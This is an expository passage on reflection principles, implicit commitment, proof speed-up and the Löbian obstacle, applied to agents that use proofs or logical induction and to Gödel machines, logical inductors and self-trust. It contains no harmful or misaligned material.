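The semantic core proves that the axioms are true and that each use of a rule preserves truth. To conclude that all theorems are true, we also need induction on the length of proofs, for a property that mentions truth. The core does not include this induction. Added to a theory that contains EA, it proves nothing new about numbers, so Isaacson can accept it. Feferman allowed induction for properties that mention truth, and so obtained Con(PA) and much more.

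The semantic core can still shorten proofs enormously. For PA, it amounts to the truth theory CT⁻ plus the statement that all the axioms of PA are true, and this combined theory has non-elementary speed-up over PA. Someone who accepts no arithmetical theorems beyond those of PA can therefore get much shorter proofs by accepting that the axioms of PA are true.

### Deriving reflection from two weaker principles

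Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), defend the stronger thesis. They propose two principles about the commitments of anyone who is justified in believing a theory T:

- **Invariance:** if EA proves that an elementary procedure turns every T′-proof into a T-proof of the same sentence, then the commitments of T include those of T′.
- **Axiomatic reflection:** if EA proves that φ(x) is an axiom of T for every number x, then the commitments of T include "for every x, φ(x)".

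Neither principle by itself gives new theorems of PA, at least with the usual list of axioms, but together they yield uniform reflection for T. Let θ(p, x) be the statement "if p codes a T-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)".

1. T proves θ(p, x) for any particular p and x. If p codes a proof of φ(x), then T proves φ(x). If it doesn't, T can verify this by calculation.
2. Let T′ be EA with all the sentences θ(p, x) as extra axioms. EA proves that T′-proofs can be turned into T-proofs, so by invariance, the commitments of T include those of T′.
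3. EA also proves that every θ(p, x) is an axiom of T′. By axiomatic reflection, the commitments include "for every p and x, θ(p, x)", which is uniform reflection for φ.

Requiring the procedure to be verified in EA prevents unwanted commitments. Suppose we add to PA the axiom Con(Z₂, n) for every n, where Z₂ is second-order arithmetic. If Z₂ is consistent, PA already proves all of these axioms, so the theorems stay the same. If that were enough for invariance, anyone who accepted PA would be committed to Con(Z₂). But EA cannot prove that the theorems stay the same, so invariance does not apply.

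Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that no theory is epistemically stable in Dean's sense, because anyone who accepts a theory must be able to recognise its axioms. They allow that a finitist might work within PRA without believing it as a whole. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* extends the derivation to theories that cannot prove 2ˣ always exists, such as the one suited to Nelson.

These arguments do not show that T is consistent. Under the thesis, someone who accepts PA + ¬Con(PA) is committed to that theory's consistency, but the theory proves that it is inconsistent. The theory of truth known as FS, after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, is a less artificial example. Its arithmetical theorems are all true, but for a certain property, it proves that each particular number has the property and also that some number lacks it. Adding uniform reflection therefore produces a contradiction.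 *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) treats consistency with its own reflection principles as a requirement for a theory of truth.

*On Reflection* (Horsten 2021) defends the more modest view that reflecting on a theory T we accept can give us a warranted belief in T's consistency without justifying that belief. This kind of warrant does not depend on evidence, so we can lose it if we find a reason to doubt T.

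### Using a theory without believing it

One can also use a stronger theory S to find results without believing its axioms. This view, called instrumentalism, goes back to David Hilbert, who wanted to justify infinitary mathematics by proving, with finitary methods, that it never leads to false finitary results. Paseau distinguishes several demands an instrumentalist can make of S. The instrumentalist might require that S is consistent, that all the sentences of the relevant kind that S proves are true, or that the weaker theory T proves those sentences too, which is called conservativity.

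Conservativity gives the clearest justification for relying on a proof that uses new axioms. If S is conservative over T for a class of sentences, then an S-proof of any sentence in that class shows that T proves it too. Someone who trusts T can believe the sentence, even if the extra axioms of S are false or meaningless. This does not extend to sentences outside the class, so the conservation theorem for WKL₀ over RCA₀, for example, does not justify believing weak König's lemma, which RCA₀ does not prove.

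The user must also have a proof of conservativity from principles they accept. Such a proof gives a bound on the speed-up, and EA can prove only bounds that stay below an exponential tower of some fixed height. The speed-up of the class theory GB over ZF exceeds every such bound, so EA cannot prove that GB is conservative over ZF. PRA can prove that IΣ₁ is conservative over PRA, so someone who accepts PRA can use the much shorter proofs that Caldon and Ignjatović found in IΣ₁.

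The size of the speed-up determines whether anyone can write out the T-proof. With WKL₀ and RCA₀, the translated proof is only polynomially longer, so the user can write out the RCA₀-proof and check it. With GB and ZF, the ZF-proof may be too long to write out, in which case the user knows only that it exists. To believe φ, they must then infer it from Pr(φ) by the reflection rule.

Even if S is not conservative, its universal theorems are true as long as S is consistent and contains Q. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a weaker theory cannot prove that S is consistent, and many philosophers took this to defeat Hilbert's programme. Paseau argues that instrumentalists don't need a proof of consistency, because other evidence can justify high confidence in it. Mathematicians have searched for contradictions in ZF with the axiom of choice for about a century without finding any. In 2006,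 the set theorist Hugh Woodin offered to give up his professorship to anyone who found a contradiction in a much stronger theory.

Evidence of this kind can mislead. For every x that anyone had checked, the number of primes up to x was smaller than a standard estimate called the logarithmic integral. In 1914, John Littlewood proved that this pattern eventually fails, and Paseau puts the first failure at about 10³¹⁶. Paseau also mentions Reinhardt's axiom, which Kunen refuted with a contradiction that was hard to find. But Paseau argues that experts in the computer age are more cautious about extrapolating from small numbers, so misplaced confidence has become less common.

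An instrumentalist cannot use Con(PA) without believing it. PA + Con(PA) is not conservative over PA even for universal sentences, since Con(PA) is a universal sentence that PA does not prove. To trust the universal theorems of PA + Con(PA), we must believe that this theory is consistent, and its consistency implies that PA is consistent. By contrast, PA + ¬Con(PA) is conservative over PA for universal sentences, so we can trust its proofs of them while rejecting ¬Con(PA) as false.

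## What should an agent with limited proof search weigh before adopting a stronger theory?

An agent that acts only on sentences it can prove in a theory T, using proofs of up to a million symbols, can keep T or move to T + Con(T). The move makes no proof longer, and the agent gains the sentences whose shortest proof is within this limit in T + Con(T) but not in T. These sentences form the gain set.

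For example, if T has finitely many axioms, then by Pudlák's bounds the shortest T-proof of the finite consistency statement Con(T, n) has between n/(log n)² and n symbols, ignoring unknown constants. The agent can therefore prove Con(T, n) in T for n up to about a million. When n is above about 900 million, every T-proof exceeds the budget, but T + Con(T) still has a proof whose length is on the order of log n symbols. The gain set also contains Con(T) itself, which a consistent T cannot prove at any length.

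### A worked example

If T is sound, so is T + Con(T). Adding Con(T) can therefore lead to a false belief only if T is already unsound. Suppose the chance that T is unsound is 1 in 10,000, and that the new axiom would then cause one extra false belief, with a loss of 50,000 units. The expected loss from adding the axiom is 5 units.

Suppose also that the agent faces 1,000 decisions and gains 2 units for each one it can settle with a sentence from the gain set. If ten decisions depend on such sentences, the expected gain is 20 units and the agent should adopt the stronger theory. If only one does, the expected gain is 2 units and the agent should stay with T. The break-even point is 2.5 decisions in 1,000.

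The speed-up theorems don't give any of these numbers. They guarantee that infinitely many theorems get much shorter proofs, but the gain set for a fixed budget is finite, because only finitely many proofs have at most a million symbols. The agent may never need any of the sentences in that set.

The kind of sentence the agent needs to prove also matters. Con(T) barely helps prove that a goal will eventually be achieved. That would require Σ₁ reflection, which takes more trust to adopt.

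The agent also can't calculate in general how much longer its proofs would be if it stayed with T. Suppose it has found a 500-symbol proof of φ in T + Con(T) and wants to know what length of T-proof to search up to before giving up. By the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, no computable function of the first proof's length gives a reliable limit. The agent could find the gain set for its own budget by checking every string of up to a million symbols, but with a twenty-symbol alphabet there are more than 20^1,000,000 of them.

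### Shorter proofs and faster searches

A shorter proof is not always easier to find. Suppose a program tries every sequence of steps, with ten possible moves at each step. A 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ sequences. If a new axiom adds an eleventh move, there are 11²⁰ sequences, about 6.7 times as many. For 100-step proofs, the search takes about 14,000 times as long, even if the proof doesn't use the new axiom.

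The new axiom still speeds up the search if it shortens a proof by more than about 4%. For example, 11¹⁹ is less than 10²⁰, so saving one step in twenty is enough. The savings in the speed-up theorems are far larger than this, but the agent loses time on every theorem whose proof stays the same length. If the agent is limited by search time rather than proof length, it may no longer reach some theorems it could prove before. The worked example should subtract the value of those theorems from the gain.

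Robinson and Wos (1968), in *Axiom Systems in Automatic Theorem Proving*, measured how much the choice of axioms affects a real search. They gave a program two lists of axioms for groups, which are systems with one operation that can always be undone. One list used a function for the product of x and y, and the other relied mainly on a relation, "the product of x and y is z". The program took less than one second to prove that every element has a right inverse with the second list, but found no proof in 288 seconds with the first. The paper's example proofs have 12 and 31 lines.

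Adding axioms that the program could already derive also helped. With the first list, the program ran for 288 seconds without proving that the left identity is also a right identity. After Robinson and Wos added two theorems about the order of multiplication as axioms, it succeeded in less than two seconds. An agent can try this before it considers Con(T), because adding theorems of T adds no new risk of error.

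A long proof can also be easy to find if it follows a simple pattern. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a search through programs that write proofs. Each program's share of the running time shrinks exponentially with its length. With ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets a share of about 1 in 10²⁰. If it writes a million-symbol proof in a million steps, the search finds that proof after about 10²⁶ steps. A 100-symbol proof with no pattern might need a 100-instruction program, which would take the search about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to find. The T-proofs of Con(T, n) that use partial truth definitions are long but follow a simple pattern, so adding Con(T) as an axiom may save less search time than their length suggests.

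### Why T cannot approve the move

The agent can't justify adopting the stronger theory by proving the new axiom in T, because a consistent T doesn't prove Con(T). Descending chains of agents avoid this problem because each successor uses a weaker theory, but here the new theory is stronger. Under the implicit commitment thesis, an agent that accepts T already has reason to accept Con(T), but this reason is not a proof in T.

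Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an agent design that requires such proofs. The machine can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, its environment and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. It rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new program now has higher utility than continuing to search for other rewrites.

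Schmidhuber lists changes to the axioms among the possible rewrites, such as replacing or extending them with theorems the machine can derive from them. This can speed up later proofs, as in the experiments on groups, but adds no theorems. Con(T) can't be derived from the axioms, so to justify adding it, the machine would normally have to prove that conclusions drawn from it are reliable, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. An exception would be an environment that rewards the machine simply for adding the axiom.

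Schmidhuber accepts that, even with unlimited resources, the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. With limited resources, it must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long. If the machine can't prove that a stronger theory is worth adopting, it may therefore miss other improvements whose proofs are short only in that theory.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is optimal in the sense that making it has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the hardware or environment. A machine with false axioms might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

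### Alternatives to a new axiom

The table compares adding Con(T) with four other ways to get results sooner. It assumes that T contains PA.

| Option | New theorems | What the agent must trust | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Con(T) | Yes | T + Con(T) | Exceeds every computable function |
| Use the reflection rule | None, if T's Σ₁ theorems are true | T's theorems that proofs exist | Exceeds every provably total function of T |
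| Install a verified checker | None, if the checker is reliable | T's theorem that the checker is reliable | About 300-fold in the Milawa test |
| Use T + Con(T) as an adviser | None | Only T | Search time, but not proof length |
| Use probabilities | None | The method that assigns them | High confidence may come long before a proof |

The reflection rule proves less than the axiom but requires more trust, because it stays consistent only if T, T + Con(T), T + Con(T + Con(T)) and so on are all consistent. If T is sound, both are safe.

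An agent can search for proofs in T + Con(T) but act only after finding a proof in T. The proofs in the stronger theory can suggest useful lemmas or show which sentences are worth attempting. This helps only with sentences whose T-proofs fit within the budget but are hard to find. No sentence in the gain set has a T-proof that short, so the agent still cannot accept any of them.

The agent could accept weaker checks, such as testing a universal sentence on 1,000 numbers. This might show that the sentence is false, but passing the test would not prove it true. An agent that acts on such evidence needs a way to judge how strong the evidence is.

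### Probabilities instead of axioms

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that assigns probabilities to sentences before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as a price in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 90 cents means a probability of 90%. A separate process slowly lists the theorems of T, and the program updates its prices every day. It must set them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues call a program that meets this condition a logical inductor.

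Suppose an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., even though their proofs are very long. The price of φₙ on day n must approach one dollar as n grows. If it kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying a share each time and waiting for the proof, gaining at least 10 cents per share.

Let Con(T, k) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with k or fewer symbols, and let f(n) be a tower of n twos. If T is consistent, it proves Con(T, f(n)) for every n, but the proofs are enormous when n is large. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability a logical inductor assigns to Con(T, f(n)) on day n still approaches 1, and that this holds for every computable function f. An agent that assigns probabilities this way can therefore become confident in these statements without proving them or adding Con(T) as an axiom.

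The same result holds for any consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list, even one stronger than T. For example, if ZF is consistent, a logical inductor that uses PA learns to trust that ZF has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. PA can prove each of these statements, so they too form a sequence of theorems.

A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also satisfy these two results. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that for any sequence of inconsistent theories that an efficient program can write down, the probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, however long the shortest contradictions are.

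*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that if a program never halts, a logical inductor learns to give a probability near 0 to the claim that it halts within f(n) steps. The paper relates this result to trust in T. If T is consistent, a program that searches T for a contradiction never halts, so the inductor learns to give a probability near 0 to the program finding one within f(n) steps.

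However, the probability of Con(T) itself settles strictly between 0 and 1, because T neither proves nor refutes Con(T). The agent might give 99% to each finite consistency statement it considers and 60% to Con(T). The remaining 40% would reflect the fact that T + ¬Con(T) is also consistent, not the risk that someone will find a contradiction. The agent therefore shouldn't use that 40% as the probability of unsoundness in the worked example.

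The agent can also consider the stronger theory without adopting it, by conditioning on Con(T). The probability of φ given Con(T) is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of Con(T). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for T + Con(T). The agent can therefore keep two sets of probabilities, with and without the axiom, and compare them before each decision.

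These results have a serious limitation for an agent with a fixed budget because they describe what happens as n grows but don't bound how long the agent must wait for accurate probabilities. For example, they guarantee nothing about Con(T, f(5)) on day 5. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also finds its prices by brute-force search, so a single day may require an enormous amount of computation.

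### Can an agent ignore contradictions beyond its budget?

If the shortest proof of a contradiction in T has a billion symbols, an agent that can only search proofs of up to a million symbols will never find it. But some of the agent's short proofs may still have false conclusions, like the one-line proof of ¬G in PA + ¬G.

If T has no short proof of a contradiction, its proofs of universal sentences give a limited guarantee. Suppose T has no proof of a contradiction with up to a million symbols, and the agent has a 400,000-symbol proof that a machine will never fail. If the machine fails at some step, a calculation in T can show this. Combining the calculation with the proof gives a contradiction, so the calculation must have at least about 600,000 symbols. If calculating each step takes about 100 symbols, the machine can't fail in its first 6,000 steps, but the proof doesn't rule out a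 later failure.

The agent would lose even this protection if its budget grew. Once the budget is large enough for the billion-symbol contradiction, the agent can prove any sentence by adding a few more lines. An agent that builds a successor with a larger budget should therefore care about contradictions it could never find itself.

The agent might hope to prove in T that its own short proofs are reliable, whatever its budget. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that limits this, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. The theorem then says:

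Suppose T proves that, for every large enough k, p(k) holds if it has a T-proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then T proves p(k) for every large enough k.

The required growth of f depends on how many symbols T needs to verify its own proofs. If p(k) is false for every k, a sound T cannot prove the guarantee. In particular, if p(k) is 0 = 1, the guarantee is that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(k) symbols, and T can prove this for all large k at once only if it is inconsistent. The agent therefore can't use a single proof in T to justify ignoring distant contradictions for every budget. It would need a separate proof for each budget, with longer proofs for larger budgets.

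Critch used the theorem to study programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. When two copies play each other, a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. By Critch's theorem, T proves that they cooperate when k is large. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that unlimited computing power does not cause the strange behaviour that Löb's theorem predicts.

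*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes other logics of belief that avoid the Löbian obstacle. It leaves open whether agents based on them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Trust without proof

Another approach is to let agents trust their future decisions without proving that those decisions are right. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a form of self-trust for logical inductors. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. The precise theorem allows for self-referential sentences such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below 50%".

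In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust in terms of expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to change what that self will do. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

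In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. For any plan in which the agent changes itself, there is then an equally good plan with the same behaviour and no self-changes, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself. They consider this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance and never has to trust a later decision.

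In another version, the agent makes each decision separately, without knowing what it will choose later. Suppose it could force its later self to take a certain action. The argument has three steps:

1. Forcing the action has the same expected utility as leaving the later self alone and supposing that it will take that action anyway.
2. This is no better than supposing that the later self will take the best available action.
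3. The agent knows that its later self will choose by maximising expected utility, and expects the result to be at least as good as the best action. Forcing the choice therefore brings no advantage.

The third step needs strong assumptions. The agent must know how good the best later action will be without knowing which action it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you choose it. The agent must also expect its separate decisions to fit together.

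The theorem allows only changes that force one later decision and cause no further changes. Adopting Con(T) could affect every later decision that depends on a proof, so the theorem does not cover it. Demski and colleagues expect that some, but not all, of these limits can be relaxed. In particular, an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

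Their argument also requires an agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Although a theory can't define truth for its own sentences, it can consistently describe its own probabilities. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the theory gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. However, no practical program can carry out this method.

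Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction instead, but two problems remain. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so an updateless agent might commit to a plan based on poor estimates. The agent also needs to consider every set of probabilities it might have when it makes a decision, but a sentence describing one complete set is far longer than any sentence to which the logical inductor has assigned a probability by then. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might solve these problems, but have not proved that the conditions work.
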